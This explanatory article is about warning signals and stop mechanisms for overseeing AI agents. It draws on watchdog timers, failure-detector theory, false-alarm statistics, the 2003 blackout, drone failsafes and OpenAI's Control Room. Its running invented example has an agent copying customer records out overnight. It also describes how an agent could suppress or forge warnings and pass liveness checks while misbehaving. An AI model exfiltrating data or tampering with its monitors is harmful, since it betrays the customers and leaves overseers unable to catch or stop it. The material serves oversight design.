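# Automatic warning signals from AI systems to human overseers, and their reliability

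## How a warning signal reaches a person, and where it can fail

An automatic warning signal is a message from a machine telling a person that a system needs attention. The absence of an expected message can also serve as a signal. Smoke detectors, hospital bedside monitors and alarm screens in power-grid control rooms all use these signals, and the people who run AI systems have come to depend on them too.

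Much of that dependence comes from agents, AI models that carry out a task in many steps by using software tools such as a web browser or a command line. A company may run thousands of agents at once, day and night, and no staff could read everything they do. Instead, software monitors the agents and sends warning signals to the overseer, the person or team who should receive them and can act on them. Each warning depends on a chain of fairly ordinary equipment, and the overseer can't see some of its failures. A screen without warnings looks the same when all is well as when the alarm software has stopped, as it did in an Ohio control room before the North American blackout of August 2003.

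### Five steps from a measurement to an action

In an invented example, an AI agent is working overnight on a company's code, and at 02:10 it begins copying customer records to an outside address. Five things have to happen before anyone stops it.

The first step is to record the event. A running system sends out telemetry, a stream of records: the commands an agent runs, the files it opens, the connections it makes, and often its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. If nothing records outgoing connections, or if the agent runs on a machine that nobody linked to the monitoring system, the copying goes unrecorded and no later step can make up for the missing data. Engineers call this a gap in coverage, where coverage is the share of a system's activity that is monitored.

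Next, a rule or a monitor has to judge the record. A rule might be a fixed limit on how much data may leave the network in an hour. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reviews what an agent does and decides whether to raise an alert. Either can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and the choice of method affects which errors occur. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) distinguishes two strategies for intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in computer records. Signature detection compares activity with a list of known bad patterns, so it has difficulty with anything new. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. It can catch new attacks, but an attacker may gradually train it to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary.

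The alert may then pass through a queue, a mail server, a chat channel and a phone network, and an expired password at any of them is enough to lose it. A person, or an agent with enough access, can also interfere deliberately, either by preventing a warning signal from being sent or delivered (suppression) or by sending a false signal that all is well (forgery).

The fourth step is getting the message to a person, which can fail. Some alerts go into a list that staff open in the morning. Others trigger paging, which contacts an on-duty person immediately, at any hour. An alert about the customer records may sit unread in the list until nine o'clock, or it may reach the engineer's phone along with four hundred others.

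Finally, the engineer has to act, which requires understanding the alert, believing it, and having the authority and means to stop the agent. Someone who dismissed forty false alarms this week may dismiss this one too. It helps to measure the detection delay, which runs from the start of the problem to the alert, separately from the time the person then takes to act. Suppose the copying starts at 02:10, the alert goes out at 02:14, and the engineer stops the agent at 02:50. The detection delay accounts for four of the forty minutes, so even instant detection would have saved only a tenth of the time.

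A warning system can be unreliable even when each step in it is fairly reliable. If each of five steps works 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 77% of the time.

### Alerts and heartbeats

Software sends an alert when it detects something suspicious, and the overseer assumes that all is well until one arrives. A heartbeat, by contrast, is a short message that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it, or the link to it, is working. The overseer treats a missing heartbeat as a warning.

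If the connection is cut, an overseer who relies on alerts won't notice, because silence is normal when nothing is wrong. Heartbeats are messages sent at regular intervals even when all is well, so an overseer who relies on them knows within a few seconds that something has failed. However, a machine at the receiving end has to count the heartbeats, and that machine can also stop. Every message the network drops also looks briefly like a failure.

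Engineers can monitor an alert channel by sending a permanent alert through it. Prometheus is a widely used program for monitoring computer systems, and Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* page describes an alert that fires all the time. It follows the same route as any real alert, and an outside service notifies someone if it stops arriving. The page lists a misconfigured alert router, bad credentials, a bad address and a firewall as likely causes. This arrangement guards the third step of the chain well but gives no information about the first two, because the permanent alert gets through even if every other rule in the system checks for the wrong thing. It also doesn't show that a person reads what arrives.

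A heartbeat has a similar limit. It proves only that some code ran and that the link carried its message. The agent in the invented case would have sent its heartbeats on time from 02:10 to 02:50, because copying customer records does not interfere with sending them. People who build embedded computers (the small computers inside cars, pumps and medical devices) have had decades to learn that a system can send regular heartbeats while behaving very badly.

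### Watchdog timers and dead man's switches

Their standard device is the watchdog timer, which counts down from a set value to zero. The software has to "kick" the timer at intervals to restart the count. If the software hangs, the kicks stop, the count reaches zero, and the timer resets the computer or puts the equipment into a safe state. The kicks serve as a heartbeat signal, and the response when they stop is automatic, so it doesn't depend on a human.

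A common mistake with watchdog timers is to have a separate hardware timer trigger the kicks, which then continue even if every useful program on the computer has frozen. *Top two mistakes with watchdog timers* (2010), a post on an engineering blog, gives the example of a watchdog that trips after 250 milliseconds and a hardware timer that triggers a kick every 200 milliseconds. A later post on the same blog, *Proper watchdog timer use* (2014), says this creates a false sense of security and sets out a stricter design, in which the software kicks the watchdog only after every task has reported finishing a round of work. A report from a low-priority task alone would be especially unreliable, since that task may be getting more time to run because the important tasks have died.

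The same post warns against letting the supervised software check whether it is working properly. Tasks should only signal that they have run, and the timer should check whether they ran soon enough, so that a defect in the software cannot also affect the check. A long countdown also delays detection. If a task should run every 5 milliseconds and the watchdog waits 800, the task is already 795 milliseconds late when the watchdog reacts.

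Even a well-built watchdog detects a narrow class of faults. Ganssle's *Watchdogs Redux* points out that a crashed program rarely stops; it usually jumps to a random place in memory and executes whatever instructions it finds there. Designers have responded with more demanding timers, such as the window watchdog, which accepts a kick only within a set interval and treats one that comes too early or too late as a fault. According to *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, a March 2026 engineering article in In Compliance Magazine, this still does not confirm that each task is performing the correct operations. For the highest safety grades, engineers use a challenge-response watchdog, which sends the processor a challenge that it must answer correctly and in time.

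One could build the same ladder of checks for AI agents. A heartbeat from a separate background program shows that the computer is on. A heartbeat from the agent's own working loop shows that the loop is running, and one that includes evidence of finished steps shows progress. None of these signals shows that the user wanted those steps or would have allowed them. An agent could pass a challenge-response test while doing something forbidden, so judging its conduct requires a monitor that examines its actions.

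A dead man's switch reverses the direction of the signal, so that a person must keep sending it and the machine stops when it ends. Typically, a train driver holds down a handle or pedal, and letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes. However, a driver who collapses onto the pedal may hold it down, so railways added devices that check for activity. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *49 CFR 229*, defines an "alerter" as a device that monitors the driver's controls for movement. If it detects none within a set time, it sounds and flashes a series of alarms, and if the driver neither moves a control nor resets the alarm, it brakes the train to a stop. A reset shows only that the driver's hand moved. Since November 1999, the Code's section on *Automated monitoring* has accepted either device on passenger trains that run where the signalling system gives no such protection, but it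 requires an alerter on locomotives ordered from September 2000.

Both devices act without waiting for a person to read a message, which is the slow part of the chain. Stopping the supervised activity when the supervising system is unavailable is called failing closed. The oldest familiar example is the dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver, who is the supervising system, becomes incapacitated. The drawback is that every false alarm also stops the supervised activity.

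### Why a slow system can look like a dead one

Computer scientists have a theory of how often to expect such false alarms, developed for networks of machines that must work together even though some of them may crash. Its central paper, Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), defines a failure detector as a component that keeps a list of the processes (running programs) it currently suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong, and the detector may revise it.

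Chandra and Toueg described detectors by two properties. Completeness requires that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes. Accuracy limits wrongful suspicions, and in its strongest form requires that the detector never suspects a process before it crashes. Neither property is useful alone, because a detector can be perfectly complete by permanently suspecting every process, which they observe provides no information, or perfectly accurate by never suspecting any.

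Completeness is easy to achieve, because a crashed process sends no more heartbeats and anyone waiting for them will eventually notice. Only one surviving process needs to notice each crash, because the processes can share their lists of suspects until all the survivors agree. Accuracy is harder. Chandra and Toueg worked with an asynchronous system, which has no upper limit on how long a message may take, how far clocks may drift, or how long a machine may need for one step of its program. In such a system, nobody can tell with certainty whether a process has crashed or is just very slow.

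Suppose a rule declares a system dead after *T* seconds of silence. Because delays have no limit, a healthy system's next heartbeat could take *T* + 1 seconds to arrive. Up to time *T*, the receiver gets exactly what it would have gotten after a crash, so a rule that declares the crashed system dead at that moment also declares the healthy one dead. Lengthening *T* does not help, because the same argument applies to every *T*, and a rule that waits forever never reports a crash.

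*AllConcur* (2016), a paper on keeping groups of servers in agreement, notes that delays in real networks do have bounds, so engineers can guarantee accuracy with some probability, though not absolutely. They don't need to know the bound in advance. In the scheme that Chandra and Toueg outline, every process regularly sends a message to say that it is alive. If a receiver times out on a sender and later hears from it, the receiver stops suspecting the sender and allows it more time from then on. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives a variant in which one machine suspects another when its reply takes more than twice the longest round trip seen so far. If no messages are lost and some limit on delay exists, the mistaken suspicions eventually stop.

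Each increase in the timeout also delays the detection of a real crash. In the simple schemes the timeout never shrinks again, so one night of network trouble can slow every later warning. The guarantee also holds only "eventually", so an overseer can't rely on it during any particular shift.

Designers must also decide what happens when a detector wrongly suspects that a process has crashed. Chandra and Toueg want algorithms that tolerate the mistake. Theirs may stall when the detector misbehaves, but they never produce a wrong result. They contrast this with Isis, an earlier system that forced a wrongly suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. An overseer faces a similar choice when an agent goes silent. Killing the agent ends the uncertainty but loses its work, while waiting preserves the work but leaves the agent running unobserved. If a broken link caused the silence,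 a stop command may not get through either, and the agent may keep running unless a timer on its own machine stops it.

The theory is about crashes, in which a process halts for good. Its definitions exclude a process that keeps running but does the wrong thing, so even a perfect failure detector would not flag the agent that copied the customer records.

### How many missing beats to wait for

Waiting for several missed heartbeats before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the receiving software raises an alarm after one missed heartbeat, a healthy agent produces about 86 false alarms a day. If the software waits for three missed heartbeats in a row, the chance that any given three are all lost is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the agent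 produces one false alarm in about 116 days. But when an agent really stops, the alarm comes 20 to 30 seconds later, depending on when in the cycle it stopped.

This trade-off works very well for one agent. But a fleet of 10,000 agents sends 86.4 million heartbeats a day, so a false alarm rate of one in a million again produces about 86 false alarms a day.

| Missing beats in a row before an alarm | Delay after a real stop | False alarms, one agent | False alarms, 10,000 agents |
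|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 10 seconds | 86 a day | 864,000 a day |
| 2 | 10 to 20 seconds | 6 a week | 8,640 a day |
| 3 | 20 to 30 seconds | 1 in 116 days | 86 a day |
| 4 | 30 to 40 seconds | 1 in 32 years | 6 a week |
| 5 | 40 to 50 seconds | 1 in about 3,200 years | 1 in 116 days |

If beats are lost at random, waiting for each further missed beat adds ten seconds of delay and removes 99% of the remaining false alarms, so five beats would seem a suitable threshold for a large fleet. But networks tend to lose messages in bursts, when a cable fails or a router restarts. If the average loss stays at 1% but the beat after a lost one has a 50% chance of being lost too, a healthy agent has about 43 gaps a day, and a quarter of them last three beats or more. The three-beat rule then gives around eleven false alarms a day from a single agent, more than a thousand times the figure in the table.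 Faults also strike many agents together. One broken router can silence all 10,000, and a single message about the router would be much more useful to an overseer than a separate message about each agent.

Engineers can improve on a single fixed timeout. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes a separate timeout for each machine, adjusted to the history of communication with it, so that a machine on a poor connection has longer to respond. Its implementations still favour completeness over strong accuracy, which means accepting some false suspicions to avoid missing a crash. Whether that is the right choice depends on the consequences of a false alarm and on who has to respond to it.

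### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Monitors that judge conduct have a different and more serious problem. If the conduct they look for is rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, applied to a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

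When bad runs are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10 million agent runs are bad, a monitor that catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones will raise 95 true alerts, miss 5 bad runs and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 95 out of about 10,095, or 0.94%. At five minutes per alert, a team would spend about 840 hours to find 95 bad runs.

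In general form, with *p* for the share of runs that are bad, *d* for the share of bad runs that the monitor catches and *f* for the share of good runs that it flags:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, *f*. A monitor that caught all 100 bad runs would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting *f* from 0.1% to 0.01% instead would raise it to almost 9%. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one good run in 105,000.

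Axelsson reached the same conclusion for computer break-ins. He imagined a small installation with a few dozen machines and assumed 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only some 2% of all its alarms would be real. In his judgement, by that point "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He acknowledged that nobody had run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most would have lost all faith in a device whose alarms were false half the time. False alarms can also help intruders. Axelsson cited a 1948 observation that an intruder does best to tackle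 an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

A lack of alerts can mislead in the opposite way, by making the monitor look better than it is. In the example of the 10 million runs, only about one in two million runs without an alert is bad. But bad runs are so rare that even with the monitor switched off, only one run in 100,000 without an alert would be bad. An overseer could rely on a broken monitor for months and be right about almost every run while missing all the bad ones.

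There are ways to reduce the problem of false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes policies that include a waiting time before the response. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher and colleagues, 2022) revisits Axelsson's argument and urges researchers to study false alarms as closely as correct detections. Adding a second monitor can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first, makes independent mistakes, and reviews the 10,095 flagged runs, about 90 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. Precision rises to 90%, but five more runs are missed.

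That independence is hard to achieve. The first monitor has already wrongly flagged every good run that reaches the second, and two AI models with similar training may well make the same mistakes. If the second monitor wrongly passes on 10% of these runs instead of 0.1%, about 1,000 false alarms remain and precision falls back to 8%.

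## The 2003 blackout, when an alarm system stopped without anyone knowing

The Ohio control room belonged to FirstEnergy, an electricity company whose high-voltage lines supplied Cleveland and Akron. Its alarm software stopped early in the afternoon of 14 August 2003, and its operators ran the grid for almost an hour and a half before one of them reported a computer problem. Shortly after 16:00, the loss of one overloaded line set off a blackout across eight American states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, and in parts of the United States it stayed off for four days.

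The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which draws on phone recordings, logs and interviews. It names four groups of causes: the operators' poor awareness of their own system, FirstEnergy's weak understanding of how vulnerable its grid was, trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and inadequate help from the regional bodies that coordinate the grid.

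### The afternoon of 14 August

FirstEnergy's operators watched the grid through an energy management system, a group of computers that gathered readings from power stations and substations. An alarm program checked the readings and produced an alarm (the grid engineers' word for an alert) when, for example, a line switched off or a voltage passed its limit. FirstEnergy's control room did not have the large wall map of the network that many others have.

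The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new readings piled up until they overflowed their allotted memory. The operators got no message because FirstEnergy's system had no notification for a failure of the alarm system. The rest of the system kept collecting good data.

The main server running the alarm program failed at 14:41, and the backup that took over failed at 14:54. Each time, the system automatically paged the company's computer staff, who started working on the problem without telling the control room. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew only a flat line at the last valid reading. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed the flat lines.

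By 15:08 the computer staff had restarted the main server. Diagnostic checks showed that the machine and all its expected programs were running, so they believed they had fixed it. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and the alarm program was still frozen.

By then the grid had begun to fail. At 15:05 a major line touched a tree and switched itself off, and its load moved to other lines. A second line hit a tree at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. None of these failures set off an alarm in the control room.

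Other people did notice, and they phoned FirstEnergy. The third line had already tripped briefly at 14:27. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring company that owned its other end, rang five minutes later to ask about it, but FirstEnergy had seen nothing. AEP rang again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site, and the operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. AEP's staff then decided to treat the reading as a "fluke". From 15:35 calls came more often, from a power station, another FirstEnergy control centre, the Perry nuclear plant and the Midwest ISO (MISO), the regional coordinator for FirstEnergy's part of the grid. One operator still thought the trouble might be "somebody else's problem".

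At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that something was "seriously sick". The report is inconsistent about this, and says elsewhere that the computer staff told the operators. One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, though he may have written the entry later. The two groups discussed restarting the whole system, but the operators thought the grid was too precarious to lose what remained of their computers during the restart.

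Smaller lines had started to fail at 15:39 under the load they had picked up. At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line, one of the last major routes into the area, tripped because its protective equipment reacted to the heavy flow as if it were a short circuit. After that, the failures spread too fast for anyone to stop them.

### A race condition, and a backup that inherited it

GE Energy, which made the system, needed about eight weeks to find the fault. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the team searched roughly a million lines of alarm-handling code and reproduced the crash in a Florida laboratory by adding deliberate delays to the program while feeding it alarms. The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act at nearly the same moment. A coding mistake let two processes write to the same data structure at once, during a window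 of only milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

GE did not say publicly what the structure was, but a simple example shows how such a loop can arise. Suppose a program keeps alarms in a chain, where each entry holds the location of the next. While one process is halfway through inserting an entry, a second process inserts another in the same place. Their changes mix, and an entry ends up pointing back to an earlier one. A program that tries to follow the chain to its end will then loop forever. It keeps using the processor, so the computer lists it as running.

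GE's Mike Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without anyone encountering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute, disagreed and blamed makers of critical systems for neglecting a large body of research on building robust software. Even if the bug occurred only once in three million hours, some utility would encounter it every few years, because more than 100 utilities used the product, and 100 systems running day and night reach three million hours in under three and a half years.

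The backup server did not fix the stalled alarm program. A backup protects against a broken machine, because when one server fails, its programs move to another and keep running. Here the alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup server failed after 13 minutes. Restarting the main server did not help either. The alarms came back only after FirstEnergy shut down and restarted every machine in the system early the next morning, which suggests that the corrupted data had survived somewhere other than the main server.

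Engineers often count on a main system and its backup failing independently. If each is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. But if every failure of the main system also takes down the backup, both are down 1% of the time, the same as if there were no backup.

### Why the operators trusted the silence

On nearly every other day a quiet alarm screen had meant a healthy grid, and the operators assumed that it did again.

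Their doubts about the first caller were reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one outside report in 100 is mistaken and that the alarm system is not working for one hour in 1,000. When an operator gets a single report of a failed line and has no alarm for it, a mistaken caller is about ten times as likely as a broken alarm system. If a second, independent report arrives, the chance that both are mistaken is only one in 10,000, so a broken alarm system is now about ten times as likely as two mistaken callers.

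That second report could change an operator's conclusion only if the operator knew about the first, and FirstEnergy's operators rarely passed on what they heard. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. The Task Force regarded this lack of sharing as the most critical reason the operators took so long to put the clues together.

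They also checked callers' reports against the alarm system, even though those reports were signs that it had failed. When AEP reported a trip, they took the absence of an alarm as evidence that AEP was wrong. An operator compared the report with the actual state of the switches only after AEP reported that the line had gone out for good.

One in 1,000 may also understate how likely the alarm system was to fail. FirstEnergy staff told investigators that its alarms had failed before, and one said he was not surprised that they had failed again. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, told The Register after the blackout that people should be suspicious of a system that is "behaving abnormally well". An hour without a single alarm was odd on a hot afternoon with sagging voltages and a power station newly out of service.

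### What a heartbeat would have caught

A heartbeat on the alarm program could have warned the operators within minutes, but only if the program had to finish its work before sending each one, as stricter watchdog designs require. The diagnostic checks at 15:08 confirmed only that the program was running, which is also true of a program stuck in an infinite loop.

If the system had sent itself a test alarm every minute, and a separate device had warned the operators after three failed to arrive, they would have known by about 14:18 that the alarm system had stopped. That is 47 minutes before the first of the three lines failed and 84 minutes before the operator's call to the computer staff. When AEP called at 14:32, the operators would already have known that they couldn't rely on their own screen.

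The operators could not have responded as a dead man's switch does, by stopping the supervised activity, because stopping the grid would cause a blackout. They would have had to read the data screen by screen and ask neighbours and field staff for help. When press reports blamed its software, GE (2004) replied that operators had access to accurate information throughout. The Task Force largely confirms this, but adds that picking out the important readings from so many displays would have been difficult, and the slow screens would have made it harder.

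Even if the operators had known about the failed lines, they would have had to cut off some customers deliberately so that the remaining lines could cope. The Task Force calculated that dropping 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed would have averted the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for this, could switch off few customers remotely, and had given its operators no simulator training for emergencies. It also did not routinely calculate what would happen if one more line failed. Industry rules gave operators 30 minutes to restore a safe margin after losing a line, and the second line failed 26 minutes after the first. A heartbeat would have given the operators a much better chance of preventing the blackout, but it's hard to say that they would have used that chance.

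It would not have kept the three lines from touching the trees that had been growing under them for years. The lines failed at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so a monitor looking for overloads would not have flagged any of them beforehand.

It also would not have helped MISO, which had a silent failure of its own. MISO relied on a state estimator, software that works out the condition of a whole network from incomplete measurements. At 12:15 the estimator gave a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off its automatic five-minute runs while he corrected the problem, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40. The estimator then ran but could not reach a solution because it had the wrong status for another line. It was not fully back in service until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. A separate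 heartbeat on the estimator would have revealed that the automatic runs were off, but it would have revealed the second fault only if it reported whether each run had succeeded.

FirstEnergy's computers did send warning signals that afternoon, paging staff when remote terminals began failing at 14:20 and again when each server failed. Communication was poor, however. The staff who received the pages could restart a server but did not run the grid, and they did not pass the warnings on. A heartbeat alarm sent to the same staff might not have reached the grid's operators either. MISO received signals that switches on the first failed line had opened, but its display did not identify them as the loss of a line, and its operators learned of the loss only that evening.

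In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry body that writes the grid's reliability rules, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and places responsibility on the people and organisations whose decisions and failures to act led to the blackout. That is fair, but one of those decisions was to run an alarm system without any check on it.

### Rules for monitoring the alarm system

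The Task Force made 46 recommendations, and its first priority was to make the industry's reliability rules compulsory, with substantial penalties. To address the failures in the control room, it called for yearly independent testing of energy management systems and for training to help operators and computer staff recognise abnormal behaviour in their automated tools. It said computer staff at FirstEnergy and MISO should not make changes that affected monitoring tools without the operators' knowledge and consent. It also wanted every user of GE's system to confirm that the bug could not recur, although GE had sent out a correction the previous autumn.

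The later standards cover the alarm program directly. WECC's *TOP-010-1*, a copy of the standard for British Columbia, requires companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies their system operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of regional coordinators such as MISO. Paging the computer staff, as happened in 2003, would not satisfy this wording because the notice must go to the system operators.

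NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples. The drafters removed the word "independent" from the requirement for clarity, and the monitor may be part of the same system as the alarm processor, but it must keep running if the alarm processor stalls. FirstEnergy's backup server would have failed that test. The standard also requires companies to set criteria for judging their data and to show operators its quality. One example of suspect data is a reading that has not changed within a set time, and a rule flagging such readings would have caught the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts.

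NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* requires an alarm monitor but sets no time limit for the notification, so a slow monitor could comply. The evidence a company may offer includes system specifications, operator logs and computer printouts. A specification shows only that someone designed a monitor. To know that it works, a company has to stop the alarm program on purpose and see whether the monitor notifies the operators.

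## Drones and OpenAI's Control Room, which act when a signal stops

The grid rules that followed the 2003 blackout require a message to the operators when the alarm program fails. A message is of little use when a small drone loses its radio link, because the operator can no longer control the drone, so its software has to act alone. OpenAI took a similar approach in November 2026 with the AI models on its research computers, which stop producing output if the system that authorises their work stops responding.

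### What a drone's heartbeat contains

Many small drones exchange messages with their ground stations (the laptops or tablets that operators use) in a format called MAVLink. Both ends regularly send a message named HEARTBEAT. A programmer's reference, Docs.rs' *Struct mavlink::common::HEARTBEAT_DATA*, lists its six fields: the type of vehicle or component, the autopilot software, the general operating mode, further flags specific to that autopilot, the system's status and the MAVLink version. The message therefore shows what kind of machine sent it and what state that machine is in, as well as that the link works.

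The protocol sets no fixed heartbeat rate because a suitable rate depends on the channel. According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, components on radio links typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the other side as disconnected after missing four or five. The same page tells programmers not to send heartbeats from a separate thread, a part of the program that runs independently with no information about the rest. A component with a fault should fall silent, but a separate thread could keep sending its heartbeats. Engineers make the same mistake when they use a hardware timer to reset a watchdog timer.

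A component may send only heartbeats until it detects another system, so a ground station that sends no heartbeats may receive no telemetry. Signing a heartbeat makes it harder to forge. Version 2 of the protocol supports signed messages, according to the introduction to MAVLink by ArduPilot, which makes free autopilot software.

### What the drone does without its operator

Copter, ArduPilot's software for multi-rotor drones, measures the time since the last heartbeat from the ground control station (GCS). By default, it acts after five seconds without one, according to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*. The software can't determine why the heartbeats stopped. The operator may have closed the laptop, the drone may have flown out of range, or a wire may have come loose.

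The owner chooses the response beforehand. Copter can ignore the loss, brake, land at once or return to its launch point, and it lands instead of returning if it has no usable GPS position. If it has already landed but its motors are still armed, it disarms them. An invalid setting such as 99 makes it return home, so a typo does not disable the protection. But the check stays off if no ground station has ever connected, whatever the settings. This avoids a false alarm on every flight without a ground station, but it leaves a drone unprotected if it takes off with a link that never worked.

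PX4, another free autopilot program, lets the owner set both the timeout and the response. For most failures, PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a pause before the main response, during which a multi-rotor drone hovers and a fixed-wing one circles, giving the operator time to notice and take over. The available responses range from a warning, through hovering, returning and landing, to stopping the motors or "flight termination", which shuts off all the controllers and can release a parachute. If two failures call for different responses, PX4 uses the more severe response.

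No single response is best everywhere, because each of them relies on something that may not be true at that moment.

| Response to a lost link | Where it works well | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | A planned route that leaves radio range | A route that another aircraft has entered |
| Hover | A signal that drops out for a few seconds | A nearly empty battery |
| Return | Open country, with power to spare | Under a bridge, or into a strong headwind |
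| Land | Clear ground below | Over water, a road or a crowd |

The response to a lost signal also depends on the vehicle. The ground-station program QGroundControl can set a small submarine to hold its current depth or surface. A fixed-wing plane cannot stop in the air, and ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a "short failsafe" that begins when radio control has been lost for a set time.

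These staged responses ease the trade-off between a slow alarm and a false one. According to PX4's guide, the timeout must be short for a drone under manual control, because the drone keeps flying on the last known stick position until the timeout expires. The guide also says that owners may want a longer delay before the main response on long-range flights, where the link is intermittent. A drone can do both if it hovers quickly and waits before flying home. A false alarm then causes a ten-second hover, which does little harm, instead of an unnecessary landing that could lose the drone in a lake.

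These systems have had false alarms from the start. In 2014 ArduPilot's developers discussed whether five seconds without contact should trigger the drone's automatic response even for pilots who weren't steering through the ground station. Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, worried that the drone would unexpectedly head home or land if someone disconnected a ground station. In a later forum thread, *Failsafe Changes*, a user complained that the lost-link response kept triggering while his screen was still updating. Someone replied that the timeout might be too short for his radio and that he might want to disable the check for now.

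Some owners narrow the check instead. UWARG, a drone team, wrote *Failsafe Procedure Under Different Situations* (2024) for its own test flights. The team wanted a response only when both the ground station and the pilot's radio had disconnected, but it found no setting for that, so it used exceptions. An automatic mission would continue if the radio disconnected, and a pilot flying by hand would keep control if the ground station disconnected. This compromise is sensible because each kind of flight still responds to the loss of the link that matters most to it. PX4 has an option for operators who fly several drones at once and expect short losses of manual control. With this option, the drone still hovers, but the operator gets no alarming notification.

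Settings can also disable a protection accidentally. In *Rover GCS Failsafe*, the owner of a ground vehicle found that its lost-heartbeat response did not work. He had no radio controller but had left on a separate check for one, which triggered at startup and blocked the heartbeat response. Someone who replied was surprised that the two could interfere and added the problem to the list of issues to fix. PX4 has a check that sends a drone home while it still has enough battery for the distance, but if the software has no estimate of the remaining flight time, the check never triggers and gives no warning. Such protections need to be tested deliberately, as a grid's alarm monitor does.

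### How Control Room withholds permission

It is easier to define a safe state for an AI research job than for a drone, because a drone that shuts down in flight can fall on someone. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks the jobs on its research computers and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the company built the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop model output if the system itself goes down.

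The design has three parts. The research job might be a training run, a test of a model or a batch of data processing. The inference engine runs the model on the chips and produces its output. The Control Room service keeps the list of jobs that may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) follows one job through the process:

1. A researcher starts the job, which registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. Registration ties the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
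2. The job attaches its identifier to each request for model output.
3. Before fulfilling a request, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has authorisation.
4. If a person or a monitor has told Control Room to stop the job, the service denies authorisation and the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the stop in the engines rather than in the job's own code. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company considered researchers' code a poor place for a critical protection because it is decentralised and changes often. The engines have fewer and more uniform paths through their code. Because the stop is in the engines, it works even if the job has a defect and does not respond to instructions.

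However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's code keeps running after a stop. It just gets no more output from the model. Suppose the agent that began copying customer records at 02:10 ran under such a system. A stop would prevent it from choosing more files to copy, but a copying command it had already started might run to the end, so someone would still have to close the connection.

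Unlike an ordinary stop command, Control Room still works when a link breaks, because the engine cannot continue without approval. The same rule applies if someone switches Control Room off or tampers with it, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

According to OpenAI's post, Control Room connects every research job that uses model output, but 凤凰网 reports that it covers all research on frontier models (the most capable ones) and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. Customer-facing models run on separate infrastructure, which Raj says already has its own way to take a model down.

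### What happens before the 35 seconds begin

OpenAI says model output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a stop instruction. The engines handle too many requests to get new authorisation for each one, so they cache recent authorisations, or store them for reuse. An engine that received permission just before a stop can therefore keep using it for a short while. In 35 seconds, a model that writes 50 words a second could produce 1,750 more words, and 1,000 copies running in one job could produce 1.75 million.

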